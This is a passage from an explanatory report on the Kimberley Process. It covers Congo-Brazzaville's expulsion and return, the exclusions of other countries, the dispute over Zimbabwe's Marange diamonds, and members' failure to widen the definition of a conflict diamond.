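National governments still had to act on the notice. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2004* (2004) removed Congo-Brazzaville from the EU's list on 17 August, 39 days after Martin had removed it from his own list.

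Mvouo complained that the chair had ignored the scheme's rules on mediation, confidentiality and the right to reply. Whatever the merits of his case, he had some reason to complain about the procedure, because the scheme had no committee to advise the chair about a member that broke the rules. Its Participation Committee dealt only with new applicants. In the report that Rock sent to the UN that November, the scheme acknowledged that the year's events had shown the need for such a committee.

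The October plenary therefore revised the committee's terms of reference to require the chair to seek the committee's advice on non-compliance. The previous year's chair would lead the committee, the vice-chair would join it, and its membership would be better balanced across regions and industry interests. These changes protect members from a hasty or hostile chair, but they also give an accused government's allies more opportunities to delay a decision.

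The new terms did not settle what the scheme could do to a member short of expelling it. Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamonds and Human Security* (2008) complained that three years of discussion about intermediate penalties had led to "precisely nothing", because someone disliked every proposal. In practice the members devised such measures case by case, as they did for Ghana.

### Where the diamonds went

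Export figures suggest that many dealers responded to Congo-Brazzaville's expulsion by exporting legally from the DRC, where the stones had been mined. *Other Facets* reported that the DRC's official exports rose by 30 percent between 10 and 30 July 2004. Rock's figures show a rise of $20 million a month, to $81 million in July. One good month could have been chance, but the annual figures also fit this explanation. The *Diamond Industry Annual Review* (2005) reported that the DRC exported 10 percent more carats in 2004 than in 2003, an increase of about 2.7 million. Congo-Brazzaville had been exporting about 5 million carats a year and was outside the scheme for slightly less than half of 2004, so its expulsion would have displaced roughly 2.4 million. The similarity between the two amounts may be partly luck, because mine output and traders' stocks also changed.

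The DRC's government gained from this. If it collected the export tax of about 4 percent that Partnership Africa Canada later described, an extra $20 million of exports a month brought in about $800,000. Congo-Brazzaville's minister expected his country to lose less than that in a year. Few diggers there probably suffered, since the inspectors had found hardly any sign of digging.

Some trade may have continued outside the club. Global Witness (2005) found that Lebanese customs had recorded $90 million of rough diamonds from Congo-Brazzaville in February 2005 and $66 million in March. Neither country was a participant at the time, so they could trade with each other without breaking the scheme's rules. A Lebanese official confirmed that the diamonds had come from Congo-Brazzaville but said the shippers had overstated their value.

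He was probably right about the value. Congo-Brazzaville's exports had averaged $6.33 a carat in 2003. At that price, $156 million would have bought nearly 25 million carats, close to the DRC's exports for a whole year, and smugglers are unlikely to have moved that many in two months. The invoices may have been overstated to launder money, which is a common practice. The customs data therefore show that outsiders traded with each other, but not how many stones escaped the ban.

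Lebanon later became a participant, which closed this outlet, but its trade was hard to explain. By 2009 it was importing about 2.5 million carats a year, mostly cheap industrial stones, and re-exporting nearly all of them. Yet it exported about 250,000 more carats of gem-quality diamonds than it imported. Partnership Africa Canada reported that the scheme had politely questioned Lebanon about this for six months and learned very little.

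### How Congo-Brazzaville came back

The Participation Committee set the terms for Congo-Brazzaville's return in September 2004, about two months after the expulsion. The government had to improve its controls and obtain an independent study of how many diamonds the country could produce. It hired French experts for the study, according to BusinessGhana's *French experts to assess disputed Congo diamond production*. Stéphane Chardon, who led the working group responsible for the readmission, said officials had to be able to trace diamonds from the mine to the point of export (Deibert 2007, *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend*).

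Another team inspected the country in 2007, and the plenary in Brussels readmitted it on 8 November, after an absence of three years and four months. The decision was close, and the government handed in its last documents that morning, according to The Namibian's *Congo readmitted to Kimberley Process against blood diamonds*.

The production study was probably the most useful condition, because it let any member compare Congo-Brazzaville's exports with an outside estimate of what it could mine. A new law would have been easier for the government to ignore. In 2008 the country exported 36,737 carats, less than 1 percent of the 2003 figure. The US Geological Survey puts the country's official 2012 output at 51,588 carats, close to the capacity reported in 2004.

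The scheme kept its own records less carefully. In 2009 Partnership Africa Canada could not find the 2007 inspection report even on the members-only website, so other governments had no easy way to check whether the country was keeping its promises.

### Three harder cases

The next table compares Congo-Brazzaville with three countries whose exclusion had weaker results. Most of the quantities come from Partnership Africa Canada's two reviews.

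| Country | Period of exclusion | Diamonds affected | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo-Brazzaville | July 2004 to November 2007 | About 5 million carats a year, nearly all smuggled in | Better controls and a production study |
| Central African Republic | 2013 to November 2024, with some regions exempt from 2016 | 418,000 carats exported in 2007, worth $60 million | Compliance with the minimum requirements, at first region by region |
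| Côte d'Ivoire | 2005 to 2014 | $9 million to $25 million a year smuggled out | A UN Security Council decision |
| Venezuela | From November 2008, by its own choice | About 200,000 carats a year smuggled out | The government's own reorganisation of the industry |

#### Central African Republic

The scheme had already suspended the Central African Republic once, in 2003, after a coup in which attackers raided diamond dealers' offices. Inspectors visited, the new government gave assurances, and the scheme soon readmitted the country. Its official exports then grew from 349,000 carats in 2004 to 418,000 in 2007. The suspension was short because the new rulers controlled the capital, where the exporters worked, and wanted the trade back.

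The second suspension began in 2013, after the Seleka rebels seized power, and lasted eleven years. No single government controlled the mining areas, so none could meet the scheme's requirements. In 2016 and 2018 the members eased the embargo and let certain regions export. This rewarded the state for regaining territory and gave some diggers a legal market. But it also gave smugglers a reason to carry stones from closed regions into open ones, and telling the stones apart depended on local officials' records.

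The plenary in Dubai lifted the rest of the embargo on 15 November 2024. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*, most of the room stood up and cheered. Hans Merket of IPIS was less happy, telling JCK that the embargo had "largely fueled smuggling and illegal activity" and had done little to curb the rebels and mercenaries who profited from diamonds.

Some of this criticism applies to any embargo, since diggers who keep selling stones after a ban are supplying smugglers. Judging whether the embargo hurt the rebels would require knowing what they earned from diamonds with and without it. But the case against the embargo is still strong. Between 150,000 and 300,000 people dig for diamonds and gold in the country, and the ban took away the legal buyers in the closed regions. The IPIS interviews suggest that many diggers lost income. Fighting was also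 still going on when the embargo ended. A month before the Dubai meeting, the International Crisis Group reported that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas, especially around gold and diamond mines.

The World Diamond Council's president, Feriel Zerouki, supported lifting the embargo because a recent review mission had found that the country met the minimum requirements. She said the embargo had stopped helping once the war was over.

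#### Côte d'Ivoire and its neighbours

Côte d'Ivoire's government had banned diamond exports before the UN Security Council imposed an embargo in 2005. The rebel Forces Nouvelles controlled the mines at issue, which were in the north. Both bans therefore affected the government's legal trade, while the rebels kept selling through neighbouring countries.

Partnership Africa Canada put this smuggling at $9 million to $23 million a year in 2008 and about $25 million in 2009. Satellite photographs showed that mining had grown quickly in some places, and some sites had industrial equipment. The sums were small for the diamond trade but large enough to buy weapons, and the UN was spending nearly half a billion dollars a year on peacekeepers in the country. The government asked the Security Council to let it sell stones from areas it controlled, as the Central African Republic later could, but by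 2009 the Council had not agreed. It lifted the embargo in 2014, after the civil war ended.

The scheme had more success in neighbouring Ghana, which was a participant and had a legal trade to lose. In 2006 UN experts confirmed earlier warnings from campaigners that Ivorian stones were entering Ghana's exports. That November the members agreed on measures with Ghana instead of suspending it. Officials began to photograph each shipment and e-mail the pictures to the importing country. They also gave free identity cards to about 3,000 diggers and started recording production as well as exports. After a year, the Kimberley Process (2007) was satisfied enough to move to risk-based checks.

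The controls made buying and selling diamonds more expensive just as easily mined stones were running short. Ghana's exports fell from 866,000 carats in 2007 to 629,000 in 2008. The new controls cannot explain the whole decline, because Ghana's largest mining company had stopped work in September 2007 and diamond prices later fell.

#### Venezuela

Venezuela stopped issuing Kimberley certificates in 2005, but people kept mining and selling diamonds there, so the government in effect let smugglers take the country's whole output. Partnership Africa Canada reported this in November 2006, and for about 18 months the Kimberley Process did little beyond sending letters.

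When a team finally visited in October 2008, the Venezuelan government chose its members and itinerary. The government barred civil society, and the team did not go to the mining areas. The next month Venezuela announced that it would stop producing and trading diamonds for at least two years while it reorganised the industry. The other members accepted this, in practice letting Venezuela stay in the scheme in return for a promise to halt exports, although it officially had none.

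The change made no noticeable difference to Venezuela's diggers. In May 2009 investigators found dealers still buying openly in the border town of Santa Elena. The state mining company had recently renewed the leases of five diamond cooperatives for ten years. Most of the stones still entered the legal trade through Guyana. Venezuela's 200,000 carats a year would have been worth about $25 million at Guyana's average export price in 2007.

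Guyana's system was one of the best in the world on paper. Each dredge operator had to fill in a weekly production sheet, and a copy travelled with the diamonds to the capital. Smugglers got around this by buying signed sheets. Exporters paid between 75 cents and $1 a carat for this false paperwork, less than 1 percent of the average export price of $124. One trader told a researcher that he had also paid three airport officials about $15 each not to search him. Smugglers had other expenses too, such as transport.

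Venezuela's government made life harder for its miners, but the Kimberley Process had little to do with that. In January 2008 an army general cut off fuel to seven cooperatives. Miners then had to pay about $290 on the black market for a barrel of fuel that officially cost $9.50, which must have taken a large part of their earnings. Only 642 carats were legally declared in southern Bolívar state that March, perhaps a tenth of what miners there produced.

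Brazil shows that a government can also be serious about stopping its own exports. After federal police arrested about a dozen people for diamond fraud in 2006, including three exporters and a senior official, Brazil issued no certificates for six months. Its new rules then required dealers to record their purchases and sales online every week, and allowed exports from a mine only if officials had inspected it in the previous six months. Partnership Africa Canada could not confirm that the inspections were taking place. But a police investigation had forced Brazil's government to act, and no one managed to do the same in Venezuela.

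### When was exclusion a real threat?

Congo-Brazzaville was easy to punish. Its dealers depended on its certificates to export diamonds mined in other countries, and expulsion made those certificates worthless. Because it had few mines of its own, no other member lost an important supplier.

Large producers have less reason to fear expulsion. US Embassy Kinshasa's *CEEC Presents Recommendations on Kimberley Process* (2005), a diplomatic cable, reported that officials in the DRC thought their reserves were too big for the scheme to expel them. The DRC had carried out few of the improvements that inspectors recommended in October 2004. The officials seem to have been right. Partnership Africa Canada found in 2008 that the DRC's controls still fell short of the minimum standards, but the country remained a member. It mined a fifth of the world's diamonds by weight that year. Expelling it would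 have hurt the nearly one million people who dug for them, and most of the stones would probably have been smuggled out through neighbouring countries anyway.

The effect of a suspension also depended on which routes stayed open to smugglers. Congo-Brazzaville's dealers apparently found it easiest to export legally from the DRC, while Venezuela's could buy Guyanese papers for very little. By the earlier formula for the cost of exclusion, a ban costs traders no more than the cheapest way around it. Better controls in Guyana might therefore have reduced the smuggling of Venezuelan diamonds more than any decision about Venezuela.

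Expelling Congo-Brazzaville was also easy because the other members, the companies and the campaigners all wanted it. They were far more divided over Zimbabwe a few years later, and they have never agreed to act against Russia.

Finally, a government needs to be able to meet the conditions for its return. Congo-Brazzaville could do so, because it only had to commission a study and reform its offices, and Ghana's tasks were similar. The governments of Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic first had to win back territory from armed groups, and losing their export markets did not help them do that.

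## Why were Zimbabwe's Marange diamonds allowed back into trade?

In November 2011 the Kimberley Process reopened trade in diamonds from Marange, a district of eastern Zimbabwe where soldiers had killed more than 200 people three years earlier. Mining companies had improved the controls in a small part of the fields, and India, China, Russia and most African members had wanted exports to resume since 2010. The United States, the European Union and their allies could withhold their agreement, but they could not stop Zimbabwe from finding buyers. They probably settled because otherwise a large producer would have sold its diamonds without any supervision.

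### The diamond rush and the killings

Villagers found diamonds at Chiadzwa, in Marange, in June 2006. A British-registered company held the exploration rights, but President Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, declared the fields open to anyone. According to Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (2009), a deputy minister told the diggers that September to keep digging and sell their stones to the state. The state's buying agency paid far less than foreign dealers, so most of the diamonds seem to have left the country through Mozambique, South Africa and Harare airport. Police took control of the fields in November 2006, but many officers took bribes or joined the smuggling. By October 2008 more than 35,000 people were digging or trading there.

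On 27 October 2008 the army arrived with five helicopters and more than 800 soldiers. For three weeks they fired on diggers and villages from the air and the ground, in an operation called Hakudzokwi ("no return"). Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people the following February and put the number of dead at over 200.

Staff at the main hospital in Mutare, the nearest city, said soldiers brought in 107 bodies from Marange in twelve days, many with bullet wounds. The morgue had room for 38, and the staff began turning army trucks away. A digger said soldiers made him help bury 72 bodies in one grave. A villager saw 22 put into another grave, and a second hospital received 17. These counts don't appear to overlap, and they add up to 218. The two grave counts each depend on a single witness, and the total leaves out the bodies on the trucks that the hospital turned away.

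An army spokesman denied that soldiers had deployed to Chiadzwa. In March 2009 the mines minister, Obert Mpofu, told parliament that, according to the police, diggers had murdered one another. The same month he told police recruits that soldiers and police in Marange were looting diamonds and refusing to leave.

Zimbabwe was then close to bankruptcy, and the government was struggling to pay its soldiers. Army units took turns in Marange so that each could profit from the diamonds. Soldiers formed digging syndicates, forced villagers and children to work in them, and sold the stones to middlemen. Largely the same people carried out the violence and the smuggling, but the Kimberley Process had rules only against the smuggling.

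### The inspectors' advice and the work plan

In April 2009, before governments acted, the world federation of diamond exchanges told its members not to trade in Marange stones. Bernhard Esau of Namibia, that year's chair of the Kimberley Process, had visited Zimbabwe in March. He doubted that suspension would help because he thought the stones would still enter the legal trade.

A review mission visited from 30 June to 4 July. In its interim report, the mission condemned "unacceptable and horrific violence against civilians" by the authorities, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Watchdog slams abuse at Zim diamond mines* (2009). According to Golan's summary of the final version, *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* (2009), the inspectors had seen three soldiers supervising illegal diggers as they washed gravel. They also found that the records for 2008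 had a gap of 470,084 carats, or 59 percent of the country's production, up from 30 percent in 2007. The team judged the smuggling to be "on the account of" Zimbabwe itself because state bodies took part in it.

The team advised Zimbabwe to suspend its own diamond trade until it met the minimum standards. The team also asked the scheme's Participation Committee to consider suspending the country for at least six months.

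The members met at Swakopmund, Namibia, that November and did neither. Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness explained in Bizcommunity's *Zim* that there was no consensus for suspension. Global Policy Forum reported that Zimbabwe used the unanimity rule to block action against itself. In 2004 the chair had removed Congo-Brazzaville from the list without asking the plenary, but Esau did not try this with Zimbabwe, a close ally of Namibia.

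Instead, the members adopted a work plan, which they attached to the Kimberley Process's *Administrative Decision* of 5 November 2009. A monitor acceptable to both Zimbabwe and the scheme had to inspect and certify every shipment from Marange. An independent auditor had until 1 March 2010 to account for the stones mined since 2007. Zimbabwe promised to license small-scale miners by June and to tighten its border with Mozambique. Soldiers would withdraw as mining companies moved in and set up their own security, but the plan set no date for this and did not mention the killings.

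Human Rights Watch pointed out that Zimbabwe had proposed the plan itself, but the plan did stop Marange's legal exports until the monitor approved them. The country's two other diamond mines could keep trading. Crisis Group's *Time to Rethink the Kimberley Process* (2010) called this selective restriction an innovation, because the scheme's embargoes had normally covered all of a country's diamond exports.

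### Conflict diamonds or weak controls?

Zimbabwe and its allies argued that Marange had no rebels, so its stones could not be conflict diamonds. They were right about the definition, and Human Rights Watch conceded that the stones fell outside it "in the strictest sense". It still wanted members to read the scheme's mandate more broadly, because the founding document's preamble mentions "systematic and gross human rights violations". But the preamble is about violations in conflicts that diamonds had fuelled, and Zimbabwe was not at war.

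Separately, Zimbabwe clearly did not meet the scheme's control standards in 2009. The Swakopmund decision found "credible indications of significant non-compliance" and welcomed Zimbabwe's acknowledgement that it had experienced "certain challenges". Leaks matter even when the stones are not conflict diamonds, because a border that lets diamonds out unrecorded can also let conflict diamonds in. The scheme had expelled Congo-Brazzaville without proof that any rebel had profited. Crisis Group thought that expelling Zimbabwe "may not legally be possible", but the Congo case suggests that weak controls were sufficient grounds.

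This approach was weak because better fences and paperwork could fix the breach. Once a company could account for its stones from the pit to the airport, members had little reason under the control standards to refuse them, even if soldiers were still beating villagers outside the fence. The United States, the EU and campaigners therefore also tried to make exports conditional on an end to the violence, which went beyond the scheme's written rules.

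Mpofu called the West's hostility part of a plot to change Zimbabwe's regime, according to The World (2010). Western governments had frozen the assets of senior Zimbabwean officials years before the Marange dispute, so it was reasonable to suspect them of mixed motives. But mixed motives would not account for the missing carats, or for the soldiers whom the scheme's own inspectors saw overseeing the digging.

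### The monitor and the arrested researcher

In February 2010 the Kimberley Process appointed Abbey Chikane, who had led its inspection of Congo-Brazzaville, as monitor. By June he had concluded that Zimbabwe should be free to sell the diamonds that two companies, Mbada and Canadile, had mined since November 2009. Kabemba (2010) reports in *The Kimberley Process and the Chiadzwa Diamonds in Zimbabwe* that Chikane wanted older stones to wait for the audit. According to a statement quoted by Inter Press Service, he found that the government had "demonstrated its commitment to meet the minimum requirements", which is weaker than finding that it had met them.

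Campaigners answered that the army was still in the fields, and Crisis Group cited a Global Witness estimate that soldiers controlled about 90 percent of them. After a further deal in July, the campaigners accepted that controls had improved inside the companies' compounds, but Global Witness said the compounds covered 3 percent of the diamond fields. Both accounts could be accurate, because Chikane was mainly judging whether the companies' exports complied, while campaigners were looking at the whole of Marange.

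Farai Maguwu, who ran a Zimbabwean rights group called the Centre for Research and Development, had documented abuses in Marange and met Chikane, the monitor. In early June the authorities arrested Maguwu for allegedly giving Chikane false information. The president of the World Diamond Council called for his release. Maguwu left custody on 12 July, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. His arrest made Chikane's favourable report harder to trust, because other witnesses now had good reason to keep quiet.

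### Two years of deadlock

Members debated the monitor's report in Tel Aviv in June 2010. Most African countries, India, China and Russia wanted to lift the ban, while the United States, Canada and Australia opposed this. *KP Conference Ends at an Impasse on Zimbabwe's Marange* (Golan, 2010) reports that the talks ran a day over schedule, and through one night until 5 a.m., but ended without agreement.

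Under a compromise reached in St Petersburg in July, Zimbabwe could hold two supervised sales, and another review team would visit. Further exports would depend on progress in ending smuggling and abuses, and local civil society would help to monitor that progress. The West softened partly because the Movement for Democratic Change asked it to, arguing that the country badly needed the money. The movement had joined a power-sharing government with ZANU-PF, but ZANU-PF's supporters had killed many of the movement's members in 2008, so nobody could dismiss it as speaking for Mugabe.

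The review team visited in August and could not agree on its findings. IDEX Online reported that community leaders and local groups told the team the police were now in charge and people felt safer. But the stockpile audit due in March had still not arrived. Human Rights Watch (2010) learned that officials had routinely obstructed the team.

The next plenary, in Jerusalem that November, also ended without a deal. Mpofu announced that Zimbabwe had permission to export, but the chair, Boaz Hirsch of Israel, repeatedly denied it. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Plenary Again Ends in Stalemate*, the United States accepted wording on the last day that would have allowed exports, but Canada, Australia and the EU blocked it.

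The monitoring group then negotiated a text with a "violence clause" setting out how members could stop exports if the violence returned. Hirsch circulated the text, heard no objection before the deadline and declared it ratified on 18 January 2011. But on 4 February the new chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced that Namibia had objected. JCK could find no one who remembered receiving Namibia's e-mail.

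On 19 March Yamba authorised exports on his own, citing the "lack of consensus". He wrote that stopping a country's exports required "a more credible mechanism that includes verification of allegations and due process" (Kuriyan, 2011, *Without Members Approval, KP Chair Authorizes Resumption of Zimbabwe Exports*). This was a reasonable demand to make of the violence clause, but it did not give the chair the power to decide alone. Stéphane Chardon of the EU, who led the monitoring group, replied that there was no consensus and that Marange stones could not yet be traded under the scheme.

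Yamba's notice also meant that a veto would now help Zimbabwe, because exports could continue until the members agreed on a text. Until then, a deadlock had mostly hurt Zimbabwe, because the 2009 decision barred Marange stones from leaving unless the monitor certified them. Yamba gave permission a second time at a meeting in Kinshasa in June. The United States, Canada and the EU objected again, and campaigners walked out.

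| Date | What happened | Could Marange diamonds leave legally? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Plenary adopts the work plan | Only if the monitor certified them |
| June 2010 | No agreement in Tel Aviv | No |
| July 2010 | Compromise in St Petersburg | Two supervised sales |
| November 2010 | No agreement in Jerusalem | Zimbabwe said yes, the chair said no |
| March and June 2011 | Yamba's two permissions | The chair said yes; the US and EU said no |
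| November 2011 | Agreement in Kinshasa | Yes for two companies, with others to follow after checks |

The decision became a political contest because it required consensus, and no inspector or panel had the power to rule on whether Zimbabwe had carried out the plan. Each government could base its position on its opinion of Mugabe, its trade interests or its view of what the scheme was for.

### The November 2011 agreement

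The EU proposed the terms that finally passed, according to a World Diamond Council statement reprinted by Core Sector Communique (2011). On 1 November the plenary in Kinshasa cleared immediate exports from Mbada and from Marange Resources, the state company that had partnered with both Mbada and Canadile. Inspectors cleared a third producer, Anjin, on 17 November.

Campaigners had boycotted the meeting, and Global Witness soon left the scheme. Alfred Brownell, a Liberian activist quoted by Global Witness, said the members had "effectively given up on Zimbabwe". The coalition complained that exports no longer depended in any meaningful way on the promises of 2009, such as removing the army. The Kimberley Process's *Rapport sur le Système de certification du Processus de Kimberley pour 2011* (2011) shows that Zimbabwe had not submitted its annual report when the meeting ended. The members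 did tighten their rules for approving decisions in writing, which should make another disputed e-mail less likely.

Zimbabwe's bargaining position had grown stronger since 2009. Its first supervised auction, in August 2010, sold 900,000 carats, and one Indian company bought 83 percent of them. Zimbabwe had enough buyers even though the American trading network Rapaport had urged a boycott and two European banks later refused to finance deals in Zimbabwean stones.

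Despite the dispute, Zimbabwe exported a large volume of diamonds in 2011, 7.15 million carats according to the Ministry of Mines and Mining Development's *Zimbabwe 2011 Annual Report to Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*. The country's other mines were small compared with Marange. Either Zimbabwe shipped very quickly in the last two months of the year, or Marange stones had already been leaving on Yamba's permission. The report has no monthly figures to show which.

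Suspending Zimbabwe in 2009 would probably have hurt the treasury more than the soldiers. Kabemba argued that Zimbabwe's membership in the scheme mattered little to officials in the illegal trade, and Mozambique, their nearest outlet, was not yet a member. But the government wanted legal sales, so the ban on them gave members some leverage. The St Petersburg deal made the best use of that leverage by releasing diamonds in batches and tying each further step to progress. By November 2011 the members had largely given up this leverage.

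### Who received the money?

The scheme's rules required Zimbabwe to account for its diamonds, but not for what it did with the proceeds. The audit in the work plan was meant to reconcile production with sales and stocks. Zimbabwe's report for 2011 lists carats, certificates and destinations, but not how much the treasury received.

Crisis Group reported that the stones in the August 2010 auction were worth about $46 million and that the government received $30 million, or 65 percent. At the auction's average price of $51 a carat, Marange's annual output of 6 million carats would have brought in about $300 million. The governor of Zimbabwe's central bank had estimated that the fields could earn the government $1.2 billion a year, so either he expected much higher output and prices or he was far too optimistic.

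Even the $300 million would have been hard to trace. Mpofu admitted that he had not used proper procedures when he let Mbada and Canadile into the fields. Mbada's chairman was Mugabe's former helicopter pilot, and relatives of Mpofu sat on both companies' boards. In April 2010 police stopped 18 members of parliament's mining committee from visiting Marange. Kabemba found that neither the government nor the companies disclosed the companies' royalty payments. The public therefore had no way to learn who profited from a stone, even if it had a valid certificate.

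### What the American sanctions did

The United States joined the consensus in Kinshasa on 1 November 2011. On 9 December, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Mbada and Marange Resources on its sanctions list. OFAC said it did this because the state-owned Zimbabwe Mining Development Corporation, already on the list, held at least half of each company. It did not have to show that either company's diamonds were tainted or its controls weak.

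The listing froze any property the two companies had under US jurisdiction and barred US citizens from dealing with them, according to the Mail & Guardian's *US imposes sanctions on two Zim diamond miners* (2011). The Kimberley Process could close the market to stones from a country or district, but it could not freeze a company's assets or penalise its owners. The United States also needed nobody else's consent to impose sanctions. In March 2011 it had already threatened to publish the names of firms that bought Marange stones, according to VOA Zimbabwe's *Kimberley Process In Turmoil After Chairman Clears Zimbabwe Diamond Sales*.

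In *USA*, an article in Zimbabwe's state-owned Herald, Nyamurundira (2011) accused the United States of defying a decision that most members supported. The two measures were legally compatible, since a Kimberley certificate allows a stone to cross a border but does not oblige anyone to buy it. Still, the listing made it easier for Zimbabwe to argue that the West would find a reason to block its diamonds whatever Zimbabwe did about controls.

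Zimbabwe's mines ministry complained that sanctions were still constraining exports after the Kinshasa agreement. The sanctions evidently had some effect, but they did not close the market. Of the 148 certificates Zimbabwe issued in 2011, 64 were for shipments to the United Arab Emirates and 32 were for shipments to South Africa. The December notice did not name Anjin, a joint venture with a Chinese investor, which the scheme had cleared three weeks earlier.

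## Why have members failed to widen the definition of a conflict diamond?

Any member of the Kimberley Process can veto a new definition, and the members disagree about whether violence by governments should count. Since 2012 they have tried several times to extend the definition beyond rebel movements. Western members and Ukraine now insist that it cover violence by state forces, while Russia and many African producers refuse. The latest plenary, in New Delhi, ended on 4 December 2026 with the original wording still in place.

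### One objection is enough

The founding document, which Britain keeps in its law as *Annex I Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), requires participants to make decisions by consensus, including any decision to change the document itself. A participant must propose a change in writing at least ninety days before the plenary. If participants can't reach consensus, the chair holds consultations, but the document doesn't provide for a vote if those fail.

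The Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any participant present, so a government cannot block a decision by staying silent or absent. The plenary must also adopt its agenda at the start of each meeting. Any participant can put an item on the draft agenda and argue for keeping it there, but a single objection can remove it. Members updated the rules in 2021, but governments were still keeping topics off the agenda this way years later.

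A negotiating draft from August 2001, quoted by Smillie, included an option for resolving such deadlocks. When consensus failed, members would decide by simple majority, or by a larger majority on certain listed matters. The negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure and settled for the sentence about consultations. They did not define consensus either. Smillie points out that the word can mean general agreement, but some governments took it to mean unanimity, as it does in NATO.

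The veto also affects what members tell the rest of the world. Each year the chair drafts a resolution about the scheme for the UN General Assembly. In 2009, according to Smillie, Venezuela and Zimbabwe each insisted on removing all references to themselves, and China insisted on removing all references to human rights. The resolution mentioned neither Venezuela nor Zimbabwe, although members had spent much of the previous two years arguing about them.

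### The attempts of 2012 and 2019

The United States held the chair in 2012, the year after the agreement on Marange. Its ambassador, Gillian Milovanovic, suggested that the definition could cover diamond-related armed conflict between states, between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. It could also cover systematic violence short of war, such as long and violent internal unrest. She was trying to reassure governments that feared others would use their internal problems as a political excuse to exclude them. *Kimberley Process in search of new conflict diamonds definition*, a news report from that year, lists Russia, China, Israel and most African countries among these governments.

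Milovanovic had indicated before the Washington plenary that the change would not pass, and it did not. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Plenary Approves Administrative Support, Delays Decision on Definition* (2012), she was still pleased that the discussion had advanced. The UK government's *UK statement on the Kimberley Process* (2025) reminded the General Assembly that members had at least agreed that they urgently needed a definition suited to modern conflicts. Milovanovic's wording would be even more contentious today because it mentioned armed force between states, so it could have covered diamonds that help to pay for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

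A new reform committee started work in 2017. The following year the World Diamond Council backed a much broader definition, described in Mining Weekly's *WDC calls for expanded definition of conflict diamonds*. It covered diamonds that "public security forces" or private armed groups used to enrich themselves through extortion, illegal taxation or driving people off their land, and diamonds obtained through forced labour or the worst forms of child labour.

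That reform cycle ended in New Delhi on 22 November 2019 without consensus, Rapaport reported. The council's president at the time had thought agreement "tantalizingly close", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. African governments mainly worried about their sovereignty and about bringing political conflicts into the scheme.

### The African producers' text

Members began another three-year cycle in 2022. The World Diamond Council's next president, Edward Asscher, told them in Gaborone that failure was "not an option". But Russia, the world's largest diamond producer, had invaded Ukraine that February, so any new definition would also be a judgement on Russia.

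In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, a group of African governments, offered a compromise. It extended the definition beyond rebel movements to include armed groups and people or entities under UN Security Council sanctions, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Makes Headway in Expanding ‘Conflict Diamond’ Definition*. The World Diamond Council said most members were comfortable with the compromise. The exact wording was not public when Diamond World's *Kimberley Process Edges Closer to Expanding Definition of Conflict Diamonds* appeared.

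The Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaigners at the scheme's meetings, saw no breakthrough. In a statement carried in Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”*, it objected that nobody could even name the main perpetrators of violence in mining areas, whom it identified as government forces, private security companies and mercenaries.

By November the proposal had been expanded to include two of the three groups, but it still left out government forces. *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025) lists those included as militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military and security companies, and "other non-State actors".

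| Text | Whose actions it covers | What they must be doing | State forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition, still in force | Rebel movements and their allies | Financing conflict against legitimate governments | Only as allies of rebels |
| US chair, 2012 | States and organised armed groups | Armed conflict or systematic violence | Yes |
| Text backed by industry, 2018 | Public security forces and private armed groups | Extortion, dispossession, widespread violence, forced labour | Yes |
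| African producers, May 2025 | Armed groups; people and entities under UN sanctions | Exact wording not public | No |
| Reform package, November 2025 | Militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies | Armed conflict or systematic or widespread violence | No |
| EU position, November 2025 | State actors as well as the others | Armed conflict or systematic or widespread violence | Yes |

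The reference to UN sanctions would have made little difference to Russia, which can veto Security Council sanctions on its own mining company. Mercenaries might have been a harder case, because a government that had invited them in could have argued that they were acting for the state and so fell outside the definition.

### The failure in Dubai

The plenary of November 2025 included the scheme's first meeting of ministers since 2002. Bin Sulayem, who chaired it for the United Arab Emirates, said that 30 participants supported the new text, including every African participant at the ministerial meeting, and that four participants at that meeting refused to agree. The African producers' association later named six that had blocked the text: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond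 Definition* (2025) at first included the United States in this list by mistake, but the Americans had not attended, even online.

The six wanted the definition to include violence by "state actors". African delegates replied that those words could violate their sovereignty. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, said in JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) that treaties never use the phrase "state actors" and that the scheme needed the UN's term, "non-state armed groups".

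Terminology can't have been the main problem, because the two terms cover different people. If members had only wanted a better phrase for soldiers and police, they could have taken "public security forces" from the text that Zerouki's own organisation backed in 2018. Her more substantial objection was that the scheme is not a political or security body and has no authority over the decisions of states.

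JCK reported that many people at the meeting thought the EU had insisted on "state actors" to target Russia. Hans Merket of IPIS said the EU would never accept a new definition from a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. He called the attempt "a lost cause" from the start, but Zerouki thought they had come extremely close to agreement.

The African association's list names only the members that opposed a text without state forces. A text that included state forces would have failed too. Jaff Bamenjo, who coordinated the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, told IDEX Online in *Sunk* (2025) that African countries, Russia and their allies did not want state forces included. The coalition said in its closing remarks, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), that "vetoes came from all sides". It did see some progress, because its phrase "systematic or widespread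 violence" seemed close to acceptance after more than eight years of campaigning.

The six had reasons both to accept and to refuse the African text. It would have covered mercenaries and militias that fight each other over diamond roads, as the Seleka factions did in the Central African Republic in 2016. It would not have made Russian diamonds any more lawful, since the original definition already does not count them as conflict diamonds. But Bamenjo argued that leaving out government abuses would lower the scheme's standards. A newly agreed definition would also have made certificates for Russian stones look more respectable, and members might not have reopened it for years, since the original has lasted for more than two decades. Meanwhile, mining communities are still waiting for a better text and have gone without the protection the African one offered.

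### The dispute over Russian diamonds

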